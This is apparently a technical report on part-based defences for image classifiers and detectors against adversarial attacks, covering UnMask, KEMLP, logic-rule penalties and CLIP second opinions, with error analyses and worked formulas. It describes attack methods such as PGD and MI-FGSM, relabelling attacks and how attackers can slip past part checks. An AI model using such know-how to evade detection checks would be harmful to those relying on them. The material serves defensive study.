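The classifier in the last row lists the parts in the picture without drawing boxes, yet it did about as well as Faster R-CNN. The rows without location match UnMask more closely, because UnMask compares part names and ignores positions.

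"Missing" parts here include occluded parts as well as absent ones, so a detector that correctly reports a saddle half hidden by a plastic bag is still marked down for it. Occluded parts are 14 of every 33.5 missing ones, or about 42%. Even if RetinaNet had reported every occluded part, it would still have needed to report about a third of the absent parts to reach 62%, and YOLOv3 nearly two fifths to reach 64%. These two detectors therefore certainly hallucinate parts on a large scale. The 28% for Faster R-CNN is harder to interpret, since occluded parts alone could account for all of it. But Kayhan and colleagues show a photograph in which it draws a box around a front wheel that isn't there, so its true rate for absent parts is not zero.

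### The score F_vv

F_vv, where "vv" stands for visual verification, combines the two recalls into one number:

F_vv = (1 + β²) · Rᴾ · (1 − Rᴹ) / (β² · (1 − Rᴹ) + Rᴾ)

Rᴾ is the recall of present parts and Rᴹ the recall of missing ones. The weight β sets the balance between the two kinds of error. In inspection, an overlooked part costs a second look by a person, whereas a hallucinated part may send an incomplete product to a customer. Kayhan and colleagues chose β = 0.1 so that a hallucinated part would cost ten times as much as an overlooked one. For Faster R-CNN the formula gives

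1.01 × 0.83 × 0.72 / (0.01 × 0.72 + 0.83) ≈ 0.72

Because β is so small, the score almost equals 1 − Rᴹ, as the table confirms. If Faster R-CNN found only half as many of the present parts, its F_vv would drop only from 0.72 to 0.71. A security check needs to give overlooked parts more weight, because they make it reject genuine bicycles. With equal weights (β = 1), the three detectors would score 0.77, 0.53 and 0.50 when location counts. The order stays the same, so the choice of Faster R-CNN doesn't depend on the weighting, but anyone comparing part finders for a security check should look at the two recalls separately.

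### Why a detector reports a saddle that is not there

The likely explanation is that the detectors learned where a saddle belongs as well as what it looks like. Kayhan and colleagues drew the average position and size of each of the 22 parts as an ellipse, and together the ellipses looked like a bicycle. The bicycles are in similar positions across the photographs, so the frame and back wheel nearly determine where the saddle must be. A network that reports a saddle there will be right for most bicycles, and training rewards correct reports however the network arrives at them.

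The positions of the false reports fit this account. RetinaNet and YOLOv3 reported about 20% of the missing parts, and Faster R-CNN 14%, in boxes that had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the place where the annotators expected the part. Random errors would rarely land so close. However, some of these boxes will have surrounded parts that were only partly hidden. Kayhan and colleagues also left experiments on context, such as moving the saddle or erasing the frame to see whether the reports changed, to later work.

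Context can't fully explain the hallucinations either. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet shared a backbone, were trained on the same photographs and had similar average precision, yet RetinaNet detected more than twice as many parts that weren't there. Part of the difference may come from how many uncertain boxes each one outputs, in which case a stricter confidence threshold would lower both of RetinaNet's recalls. These uncertain boxes barely affect average precision, which is why, according to Kayhan and colleagues, researchers had largely ignored the problem. It also means that UnMask's average precision of 0.56 doesn't show how often its part finder hallucinates.

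### The same fault in vision-language models

The three DelftBikes detectors are old, but much newer models make a similar mistake. After the test on ordinary photographs, Guo and colleagues removed the named part from each of the 118 pictures, mostly with an AI image editor, and discarded edits that looked unnatural. They then asked the same question again. The correct answer was now "not visible". These are the results for five of the ten models, in per cent:

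| Model | Part there: either "visible" answer | Part removed: "clearly visible" | Part removed: "hard to see" | Part removed: "not visible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3 | 16.1 | 39.8 | 44.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8 | 51.7 | 0.8 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96.6 | 27.1 | 2.5 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9 | 22.9 | 1.7 | 75.4 |

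Even the best model reported removed parts as present about a quarter of the time. If the program reading the answers counts a part as present only when the answer is "clearly visible", the rate of hallucinated parts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 drops from 56% to 16%. The program would also miss some real parts that are harder to see, but the published figures for the unedited photographs don't separate these from the clearly visible ones.

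Guo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated result from a perfect object detector, reporting that the part was absent. Most models improved, but even when the result was presented as a correction to their first answer, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (82.2%) and Kimi K2.5 (76.3%) got more than three quarters of the cases right. A system that combines a segmenter with a vision-language model should therefore not leave the final decision to the language model, which may override correct evidence. A few lines of code can combine the two results more reliably.

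The dataset is small and its makers picked the photographs by hand, so they present it as a probe rather than a ranking of models. But two larger studies of counting had similar results. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal, and asked five models to count. All five models were perfect on the unaltered images, but their accuracy averaged 2.12% on the altered animals and 17.05% across all seven kinds of image. About three quarters of the answers were the usual number for the object, such as four legs for a puma with five.

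In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) object that this earlier test includes large numbers and geometric patterns, so some of the errors may come from difficulty in counting. Their 554 pairs of images mostly involve small numbers, and people answered correctly for 97.5% of the altered images. Sixteen newer models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. The better score suggests that the first test exaggerated the problem, though it is still large. The models also missed removed parts more often than added ones, which is a problem for a part check because it depends on noticing absent parts. When an object had fewer parts than usual, the models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases, compared with 22% to 36% when it had extra parts.

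The fault seems to arise after the image encoder, the component that turns pixels into features. Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the encoders' features for the leg-counting task, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The features therefore contained information about the extra leg, even though the models' answers didn't reflect it. A part finder could perhaps use the encoder with a small classifier and bypass the language model, but it would again need labelled examples.

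Some models wrongly report complete objects as incomplete. In *FORGE* (2026), a manufacturing test, Seed 1.6 recognised only 43.3% of complete assemblies as complete, though it scored 89.5% on most kinds of missing part. The object detectors that Guo and colleagues tried missed parts that were present. At its usual threshold, OWLv2 rarely reported removed parts but missed some real ones, and YOLOE missed about 30% of the real parts even at a threshold of 0.01. Results on whole objects, or on parts from other studies, are therefore a poor basis for choosing a part finder. It needs to be tested on the parts in the table, both when they are present and when they are missing.

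### When a hallucinated part defeats the check

In all these experiments the missing part belonged to the object in the picture. A bicycle relabelled "bird" is different because the missing parts, such as a beak, belong to a bird. The bicycle's frame and wheels may lead a part finder to add pedals that aren't there, but they shouldn't lead it to add a beak. Hallucinated pedals would even help the check, since they are further evidence against "bird". DelftBikes has only bicycle parts, so it can't be used to measure how often a part finder reports a beak on a bicycle.

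The danger is greater when the real object resembles the false label. Suppose that an attack makes a detector report a child's kick scooter as a bicycle. The scooter has wheels and a handlebar but no saddle, pedals or chain wheel, and the check demands all three of these. If the part finder reports each missing part with probability 0.62, as RetinaNet did on DelftBikes, the chance that the scooter passes is

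0.62³ ≈ 0.24

If all three parts must be found, Faster R-CNN, the better part finder, would let through about 2% of such attacks (0.28³ ≈ 0.02), and the worse one would let through 24%. If two of the three parts were enough, these figures would rise to 19% and 68%.

These figures assume that the three errors are independent. That is probably wrong, because if the wheels and handlebar cause one false report, they are likely to cause the others too. If the three errors always occurred together, the scooter would pass 62% or 28% of the time. The true rates should lie between these limits and the lower figures that assume independence. The error rates also come from real bicycles, and a scooter might produce fewer false reports because it looks less like a bicycle.

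Context probably matters for fabricated detections too. For example, hallucinated pedals would be more likely in a false "bicycle" box beside a full bicycle rack than in one on an empty road.

### Making the part finder less dependent on context

The obvious remedy is to show the part finder less of the picture. Vo and colleagues removed the background from their altered images, and average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%. That average covers everything from animals to chessboards, so it doesn't predict accuracy on bicycle parts. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, even the rest of the object, and gained only 4.3 percentage points. They point out that a single leg or feather can be enough to reveal which animal it is. Guo and colleagues let three models crop and adjust the images themselves, which changed the models' results by less than five points.

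Tight crops also have drawbacks. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), a study of how models identify object parts, notes that a part may be unrecognisable once it is separated from its object. A black shape on a tube is recognisable as a saddle mainly because of where it sits. Cropping to a single part also requires knowing where that part should be, which brings back the assumption that caused the trouble. Each crop needs a separate run, so at 0.89 seconds per run, ten crops would take about nine seconds unless the hardware could process them together. A reasonable compromise is to crop to the detected box with a small margin, which removes neighbouring objects but keeps the bicycle whole.

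Instructions take less effort but help little. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images had been altered, accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason at length added 3.8. Leaving the detector's label out of the question is also sensible, though the evidence is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that adding the subject's name to the image lowered accuracy by two to six points, while Alzahrani and colleagues found almost no effect when they replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question. Neither study tested a false name, which a relabelling attack would supply.

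Training on objects with missing parts addresses the cause more directly, but the examples have to resemble the real task. Guo and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on pictures of such objects. It recognised only 42.5% of the removals, fewer than any of the ten general models. They suspect that the gaps in its training pictures were too obvious, or that the model was too small. For bicycles, DelftBikes already has labels for absent parts, though its tidy photographs of single bicycles are unlike most street scenes.

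### Separating the part finder from the protected detector

An attack on the detector can also disturb the part finder, so the two models should have as few weaknesses in common as possible.

Separate training data is one way to achieve this, but UnMask's training data is only partly separate. Freitas and colleagues trained the part finder on PASCAL-Part and the protected classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2010 and part of ImageNet. PASCAL-Part reuses PASCAL VOC photographs, so the part finder and the classifiers probably learned from many of the same pictures with different labels. A fully separate set would need new photographs and new outlines. If the new photographs came from a different kind of camera or scene, the part finder might miss more real parts.

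A separate backbone for the part finder is easier to arrange. If the detector and the part finder share a backbone, the program computes the image features only once, but the defence is weaker because an attack that corrupts those features affects both outputs. Two backbones need more memory and computing time, although they can run in parallel. They also aren't fully independent if both started from the same pre-trained weights or have similar designs. For example, Mask R-CNN usually has a ResNet as its backbone, and a ResNet was one of the two classifiers that UnMask protected.

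The UnMask results roughly indicate how much an attack on the classifier also disturbs the part finder. On the three classes with the least part overlap, the system named the object correctly in 94% of unattacked images when it protected the ResNet. Under one attack, this fell to 82% when pixels changed by up to 8 brightness levels, and to 68% at up to 16 levels. UnMask can correct a wrong label only if the part finder still works, so the changes must have disturbed the part finder even though the attacker targeted only the classifier. Freitas and colleagues suspect that this attack transfers unusually well between models. Testing with random noise of the same strength would show how much of the loss comes from transfer and how much from a generally worse image.

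Another option is to run two different part finders and count a part only when both report it. If their errors were independent, combining RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN at their DelftBikes rates would reduce false reports to about 17% of missing parts (0.62 × 0.28). It would also reduce recall to about 75% of the parts that are present (0.90 × 0.83). False reports would probably fall by less than this, because both detectors learned where a saddle belongs from the same photographs.

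## Comparing the parts with the label and deciding

After the part finder lists the parts in an image, the check tests whether they fit the label. UnMask counts the shared parts, which is simple but treats every part as equally informative. Other rules give parts different weights but need more data to set up.

### UnMask's procedure

Freitas and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The protected classifier M labels the image X, giving ŷ = M(X).
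2. The part finder K lists the parts it finds in the same image, giving the set F.
3. The program looks up the set E of expected parts for ŷ and computes the Jaccard similarity, the number of parts in both sets divided by the number in either: s = |F ∩ E| / |F ∪ E|. It flags the image as attacked if the distance d = 1 − s reaches a threshold t.
4. If it flags the image, the program compares F with the list of every class and outputs the class with the highest similarity.

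Anyone implementing the method from the 2020 paper should take the threshold test from the pseudocode and the relabelling from the prose, because the prose has an error in the first and the pseudocode has one in the second. According to the prose, an image is benign if the distance d is greater than the threshold t, which would accept a bicycle labelled "bird" and reject a perfect match. The pseudocode correctly requires d to be below t. The error probably arose during rewriting, since in 2019 Freitas and colleagues called an image benign if its similarity, not its distance, was above t.

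The relabelling step in the pseudocode has two errors. It picks the class with the lowest similarity, and it compares each list with the expected parts instead of the found ones. As written, it would relabel the bicycle as the class whose parts are least like a bird's.

### The rule in numbers

UnMask describes a bicycle by five parts: handlebar, frame, wheels, saddle and pedals. Suppose the classifier outputs "bird" and the part finder detects a wheel, a saddle and a frame. None of these is on the bird list, so s = 0 and d = 1, and the program flags the image. The detected parts and the bicycle list have three parts in common and five distinct parts in total, so s = 3/5 = 0.6. Bicycle is the best match and becomes the new label.

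The rule does less well on the PASCAL-Part lists, in which a motorbike has four of the bicycle's five parts (all but the chain wheel) and a bird has eight others. These are the similarities for five possible reports about a real bicycle:

| Parts found | Bicycle | Motorbike | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheel, handlebar, saddle | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| wheel, handlebar, saddle, chain wheel | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
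| wheel | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| wheel, handlebar, saddle, and a rider's head, torso and leg | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the wrong class scores highest. When every found part is on both lists, the similarity is the number of found parts divided by the length of the list, so the shorter list always scores higher. With these lists, "bicycle" can score higher than "motorbike" only if the part finder detects the chain wheel.

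The third row shows how a false alarm can lead to a wrong label. If a parked car hides most of an unmanipulated bicycle, the similarity to "bicycle" is only 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, the program would flag the image and relabel the bicycle as a motorbike. A safer version would change the label only if another class fits better by a clear margin, and otherwise report that the parts are inconclusive.

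A rider's parts lower the bicycle's similarity from 0.60 to 0.38. They also raise the bird's from 0 to 0.27, because birds have heads, torsos and legs too. A bicycle relabelled "bird" would then pass at a threshold of 0.75.

UnMask uses one threshold for all classes, which also makes it more likely to flag objects with long part lists. Two visible parts give a motorbike a similarity of 2/4 = 0.5 but a bird only 2/8 = 0.25, so a threshold of 0.7 on the distance (1 − similarity) accepts the motorbike and flags the bird. It would be easy to set a separate threshold for each class, for example so that the check rejects the same share of unmanipulated photographs in every class.

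### How well UnMask detected attacks

Freitas and colleagues tested the 2020 version on photographs from Flickr, using between 2,351 and 4,129 for each set of classes. They made sure that none duplicated the ImageNet or PASCAL VOC pictures by using a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. As in 2019, each photograph contained only one class of object.

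The attacks used two methods. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the pixel-changing step described earlier. MI-FGSM does the same but follows a running total of past gradients, which makes the result more likely to fool other models too. Each method was tested with two kinds of limit. A per-pixel limit of 8 or 16 means no value may change by more than that many brightness levels. A whole-image limit of 300 or 600 caps the combined size of all the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares). On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for such networks, a limit of 300 allows an average change of less than one level.

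Freitas and colleagues tested detection only on images where the attack had succeeded, each paired with its original, so half the images were attacked. All the attacks were grey-box. Their best reported result was detecting 96.75% of attacked images, with false alarms on 9.66% of the originals. This was on CS3a, the three-class set with the least part overlap, against MI-FGSM with a whole-image limit of 300. In 2019 the corresponding figures were 92.67% and 9.67%, on ImageNet photographs against PGD with a per-pixel limit of 8.

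These pairs of figures depend on the threshold, but the area under the curve does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher distance than a randomly chosen original, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. On CS3a, with a DenseNet as the protected classifier, the area was between 0.95 and 0.97 for all eight combinations of attack and limit.

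Detection was no worse under the stronger attacks. When the per-pixel limit for PGD doubled from 8 to 16, the area rose from 0.950 to 0.958, even though the part finder made more mistakes. This is probably because the distance is also 1 when the part finder finds nothing. Some of the detected images may therefore have had no recognisable parts, rather than parts of the wrong object. If so, the check would also reject an unmanipulated photograph that was noisy enough.

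### How well it recovered the right label

To test relabelling, Freitas and colleagues used only attacked images and counted how often the final label was correct. They compared UnMask with adversarial training, with changes to the attacked images limited to 4 levels per pixel. The table gives the share of correct labels for the ResNet classifier, with the class sets ordered by part overlap.

| Attack and limit | No defence, CS3a | Adversarial training, CS3a | UnMask, CS3a (7%) | UnMask, CS5a (24%) | UnMask, CS5b (29%) | UnMask, CS3b (50%) |
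|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| PGD, 8 per pixel | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PGD, 16 per pixel | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| PGD, 300 whole image | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| PGD, 600 whole image | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| MI-FGSM, 8 per pixel | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
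| MI-FGSM, 16 per pixel | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MI-FGSM, 300 whole image | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| MI-FGSM, 600 whole image | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The attacks with a whole-image limit sharply reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy but hardly affected UnMask, because they change the pixels so little that the part finder still works. The attacks with a limit of 16 per pixel disturb the part finder much more, and in the worst case only 55% of the final labels were right.

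Averaged over all attacks, class sets and both classifiers, UnMask's accuracy was about 31 percentage points higher than that of adversarial training. The comparison probably favours UnMask. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell as low as zero, which suggests that the attacks used that network's own gradients, whereas nobody attacked UnMask's part finder directly. The attacks could also change each pixel by up to 8 or 16 levels, well beyond the 4 used in training.

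Freitas and colleagues conclude that part overlap matters more than the number of classes. They cite MI-FGSM at 8 levels, where five classes with 24% overlap (79% correct) beat three classes with 50% overlap (77%). In the full results, however, the five-class CS5b did worse than the three-class CS3b in 13 of 16 comparisons across both classifiers, and equally well in the other three, despite having much less overlap. The number of classes seems to matter as well, because the relabelling step has more possible wrong answers when there are more classes.

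Accuracy on unattacked images was 97% to 98% without a defence and 91% to 94% with UnMask. The UnMask figures for the two classifiers are identical to two decimals in all four class sets, which suggests that the label came from the parts alone. A working system would keep the classifier's label for every image it accepted, so it might lose less accuracy than this.

### The Leiden thesis

Xiong (2021), in *Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep learning*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, rebuilt UnMask and tried to improve it by changing the protected classifier. The new classifier was a ResNet-101 with four denoising blocks. Each block replaces every value xᵢ in the network's feature map by an average over the whole map, in which similar values count more:

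yᵢ = (1 / C) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

Here f measures similarity and C scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Another small layer then processes the result, and the network adds the output to the original features. The averaging is meant to remove the unusual activations that an attack causes.

Across the eight attacks and four class sets, the average share of correct labels rose from 80.48% to 87.01%. The largest gain, from 61.88% to 77.42%, was under MI-FGSM with 16 levels per pixel, where UnMask had been weakest. The thesis gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

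The denoising blocks may not account for all of the improvement, because the baseline used a DenseNet. In Xiong's preliminary test on a small set of dogs and birds, switching from the DenseNet to a plain ResNet-101 raised the average from 77.6% to 80.8%. A different classifier can help even though the final label comes from the parts, because the attacker computes the changes to the image against the classifier. With a different classifier the changes are different, and they may disturb the part finder less.

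The thesis is a weaker replication than it appears. After rounding, 31 of its 32 baseline figures match the published DenseNet figures. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, so the baseline probably used the models that Freitas and colleagues had released. If so, the thesis confirms that the released system produces the published numbers, but not that a newly trained part finder would do as well.

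### Weighting parts by how well they separate classes

Unlike Jaccard similarity, which gives a headlight and a chain wheel the same weight, a likelihood ratio can use the fact that most motorbikes have a visible headlight and most bicycles don't. It extends the earlier calculation for a single wheel or chain wheel to the part finder's whole report.

Let q(k, c) be the share of unattacked photographs of class c in which the part finder reports part k. If the reports of different parts are independent within each class, the ratio between classes a and b is

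P(F | a) / P(F | b) = Π over found k of q(k, a) / q(k, b) × Π over k not found of (1 − q(k, a)) / (1 − q(k, b))

The parts that the part finder did not report also count. An example is the report of a wheel, a handlebar and a saddle, which matched the motorbike best by Jaccard similarity. The rates below are invented, and those for the wheel and chain wheel are the same as in the earlier example.

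| Part | Found? | Rate for bicycles | Rate for motorbikes | Factor in favour of the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | yes | 95% | 95% | 1.00 |
| Handlebar | yes | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Saddle | yes | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| Chain wheel | no | 60% | 5% | 0.42 |
| Headlight | no | 20% | 80% | 4.00 |

The product is about 2.2, so the same report now favours the bicycle, mainly because a motorbike would usually have shown a headlight. But 2.2 to 1 is weak evidence. If the check required odds of at least 20 to 1 to overturn a label, it would keep the label "motorbike". The wheel alone, at 48 to 1, would be enough to overturn the label "bird".

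The rates have to come from photographs not used to train the part finder, or they will make it look more accurate than it is. With 20 classes and 44 parts, there are 880 rates. If the part finder never reported a wheel in 200 photographs of birds, a rate of exactly zero would let a single false report of a wheel outweigh all the other evidence. The usual remedy is to add one imaginary photograph with a reported wheel and one without, which gives a rate of 1/202, or about 0.5%.

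Hallucinated parts also make correctly detected parts weaker evidence. If the part finder detected chain wheels on 28% of motorbikes, the rate at which Faster R-CNN hallucinated missing parts on DelftBikes, finding one would favour a bicycle over a motorbike by only 2.1 to 1 instead of 12 to 1.

The assumption of independence is the weakest point, because hallucinated parts are likely to occur together and multiplying their factors would count one mistake several times. It is safer to group parts that tend to appear together and limit how much each group can contribute. The rates are also a problem because they describe unattacked images, while the check matters most on attacked ones.

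### Logical rules with a penalty

Some knowledge about parts is easier to write as a rule than as a table of rates. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, turn logical rules into a number that measures how badly a network's output breaks them. The network gives each class a score between 0 and 1. "And" becomes multiplication and "not a" becomes 1 − a, so the rule "if A, then B" has the penalty

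a · (1 − b)

The penalty is high only if A scores high and B scores low. The program multiplies each rule's penalty by a weight, adds up the results, and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

Their introductory example has four classes: cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle. A cat is an animal, a motorbike is a vehicle, no vehicle is an animal, and every image belongs to at least one of the four classes. An attacker might alter a photograph of a motorbike to raise its score for "cat". If the score for "animal" stays low, the output breaks the rule that a cat is an animal, and the program can reject it.

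The same method works for parts. Take the rule that a bird must show a head, a beak or a wing. The penalty is the bird's score multiplied by (1 − score) for each of the three parts. Suppose that a bicycle relabelled "bird" has a bird score of 0.9 and scores of 0.1 for a head, 0.1 for a beak and 0.05 for a wing. The penalty is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.69

For a real bird seen from behind, with scores of 0.8 for the head, 0.1 for the beak and 0.9 for the wing, it is

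0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.02

The real bird's hidden beak would lower its Jaccard similarity, but this rule requires only one of the parts to be clearly visible. The rule also uses the part finder's confidence, which UnMask discards when it reduces the output to a list of names.

Melacci and colleagues also use the rules in training, where the network learns to keep the penalties low on images without complete labels. Its scores then tend to satisfy the rules on ordinary images and break them on unusual ones, which makes the penalty useful for detection. Because a single network produces all the scores, the check adds almost no computation. But an attack on that network can affect every score, including those meant to expose the attack.

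Melacci and colleagues found that the rules helped most against attackers who did not know them. An attacker who knew them could get past the check, but only by making larger changes to the image. They do not settle how hard it would be to infer the rules in practice. For everyday objects, the rules would be easy to guess, such as that a check on birds involves beaks and wings.

The example's rule that every image must belong to some class doesn't carry over to object detection. In a classifier, the rule catches attacks that suppress all the scores, which is equivalent to hiding an object from a detector. But most regions of a detector's input contain no object of a class it recognises, so an empty region is no cause for suspicion.

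### Learning how much each rule should count

In the penalty method, someone has to choose each rule's weight. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) instead learn the weights from data in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. Their system, KEMLP, combines a main classifier with several simpler models to classify traffic signs. If the main classifier reports a stop sign, for example, another model checks for an octagon.

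KEMLP distinguishes necessary conditions, such as "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon", from sufficient conditions, which have the form "if the model finds a certain feature, the sign must be a stop sign". For birds, a visible head or torso would be close to necessary and a beak close to sufficient.

Let o be 1 if the system decides that the object is a bird and 0 if not. The probability of each decision is proportional to

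exp( b + w\* · [o agrees with the classifier] + Σ wₖ · [rule k holds] )

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, the w's are weights, and b is a constant for each decision. Suppose that the classifier has weight 2, that two necessary conditions ("a bird shows a head or torso" and "a bird has no wheels") have weight 1.5 each, and that b is zero. On the bicycle labelled "bird", the decision "bird" agrees with the classifier but breaks both rules, so its total is 2. The decision "not a bird" contradicts the classifier but breaks neither rule, so its total is 3. The probability of "bird" is therefore

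e² / (e² + e³) ≈ 0.27

and the system rejects the label. A sufficient condition such as "anything with a beak is a bird" changes nothing here. No beak is visible, so the rule holds under either decision. A hidden beak thus costs a real bird nothing, whereas a part in the necessary group counts against the label whenever it is out of sight.

Gürel and colleagues also prove that many mediocre models can add up to a reliable decision. In the simplest case there are n models of each kind. Each gives the correct signal with probability α and a false one with probability ε, and the main classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. The accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, is then at least

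1 − exp( −2n(α − ε)² )

As a rough illustration, α and ε can be set to the recalls for present and missing parts on DelftBikes. For Faster R-CNN these are 83% and 28%, a difference of 0.55, and with n = 5 the formula guarantees an accuracy of 95%. RetinaNet's rates of 90% and 62% differ by only 0.28, and the guarantee drops to 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. The defence therefore benefits more from a part finder that hallucinates less than from one that finds slightly more real parts.

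The proof assumes that the models make independent errors and, in this simple case, that an attack doesn't change their error rates. A part finder meets neither condition, because one network reports all the parts and an attack on the classifier can also disturb that network.

The experiments used 12 types of German traffic sign, cropped to 32 × 32 pixels, and simpler models for colour, shape and content. In one test, stickers on stop signs misled the classifier, which got only 5% of the signs right. With the rules it got 87.5% right, and its accuracy on clean signs stayed at 100%. All the accuracies in this test are multiples of 2.5%, so it may have involved only 40 images. A second test changed pixels by up to a fixed number of brightness levels:

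| Largest change per pixel | Classifier alone | Classifier with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% |

With the rules, the system scored about one point lower on clean images and 18 to 35 points higher on attacked ones. In both tests, as in the UnMask experiments, the attacker had full knowledge of the main classifier but did not attack the other models directly. Gürel and colleagues also built a substitute copy of the whole system and used it to run black-box attacks.

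Traffic signs suit such rules especially well because regulations fix their shape and colour. A bicycle's pedals may be hidden from the camera, so rules about its parts have more exceptions and would get lower weights. The weights also depend on an assumption about how common attacks are. Gürel and colleagues set this frequency separately for the two tests, but the operator of a street camera would have to guess it.

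### Second opinions that use no parts

A check can also get a label directly from another model. *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (2024) presents Multi-Shield, which adds a second classifier based on CLIP. CLIP needs only the names of the classes, so nobody has to write a class-part table or outline parts such as wheels.

For ordinary classifiers, Multi-Shield raised accuracy under attack from near 0% to over 90% on several datasets, mostly by rejecting the attacked images. This result is more comparable to UnMask's detection rate than to its relabelling accuracy, because a rejected image gets no corrected label. For classifiers that already had some protection, the average gain was only 3.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 5 on ImageNet, because these classifiers already get more of the attacked images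 right. The evaluation also went beyond the UnMask experiments by including an adaptive attack that tried to fool the classifier and CLIP together.

Vision-language models also need protection, and *VALD* (2026) defends them by detecting attacked images in several stages. A similar screening step could be useful before a part check that uses a vision-language model to find the parts.

Checking parts would explain a mismatch to the operator, for example "labelled bird, but two wheels and a saddle found", while a second label would only show that two classifiers disagree. A check on parts would also be harder to attack, at least in principle. However, CLIP can compare a boat or a sofa with its name even though PASCAL-Part lists no parts for them, and it can use the overall shape to tell a bicycle from a motorbike when every visible part fits both. The published results don't show which approach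 is better, because the tests used different images and counted success differently.

A system could also use both by adding CLIP's label to KEMLP's formula as another term, with its own learned weight, alongside the rules about wheels and beaks. The label and the list of parts would be less independent if the part finder were built on CLIP, as PCA-Seg is, because an attack on CLIP could then corrupt both at once.

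## False alarms and what to do when an object fails the check

Most detections that a part check examines will be genuine, so how often it rejects genuine objects matters at least as much as how many attacks it catches. UnMask's false-alarm rate of 9.66% came from photographs that each showed one class of object, but in a street, parts are out of view for many ordinary reasons.

### Why a real bicycle fails

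The most common reason a real object fails the check is probably occlusion, where one thing blocks the view of another. A rider's legs cover the pedals and the chain wheel, and a long coat can cover the saddle. In the dashcam videos of *D²-City* (2019), other objects hid at least a little of 45.23% of the annotated objects. Most of those objects were cars, so the share for bicycles may differ. The edge of the image cut off part of 5.71% of the objects. This truncation can remove a bicycle's front wheel and handlebar together.

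The viewing angle matters because a wheel looks round only from the side. Mangubat and Gilroy (2025), in *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model*, give tyre widths of 20 to 60 mm. A 26-inch wheel is about 66 cm high. If it is 66 pixels high in an image taken from directly behind, it appears as an upright bar two to six pixels wide.

The farther away an object is, the smaller its parts appear in the image. In tests on COCO, an object usually counts as small if it covers at most 32 × 32 pixels and as large from 96 × 96, according to *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of mobility aids. *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best detector had an average precision of 75.9% on large objects but only 39.2% on small ones. A bicycle is about 1.7 m long and a pedal about 10 cm, so a pedal is 32 pixels long only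 when the bicycle is 544 pixels long. That is most of the width of the 640-pixel images that this detector works on. The best basic model in *PACO* had an average precision of 47.3% for whole objects and 22.0% for their parts, a gap that *PACO* attributes to size.

Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012) measured both effects on bicycles in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*. They tested two detectors of the time, one of them a later release of the deformable part model, on PASCAL VOC photographs. They scored the detectors with a form of average precision, adjusted so that groups with different numbers of objects are comparable.

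| Bicycles | Deformable part model | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tenth | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Largest tenth | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Nothing in front | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Slightly occluded | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Moderately occluded | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Slight occlusion did not lower the detection scores, probably because bicycles in photographs are so often partly hidden that the detectors had learned to recognise them that way. A part finder might learn to do the same from photographs of bicycles with riders. However, these scores measure only the detection of whole bicycles, and a bicycle that the detector misses never reaches the check. The false alarms come from bicycles that are large and clear enough to detect but whose parts are too small or too hidden to find.

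Some real bicycles lack parts, as many in DelftBikes did. A recumbent bicycle has all the usual parts, but in unusual shapes and places, so a part finder trained on ordinary bicycles may not recognise them.

Finally, the part finder misses parts that are in plain view. Mangubat and Gilroy trained a model to outline wheels, frames and handlebars, first on a collection of pictures of bicycles and similar vehicles, then on a set that also included street scenes from Beijing. Their counts of found parts were:

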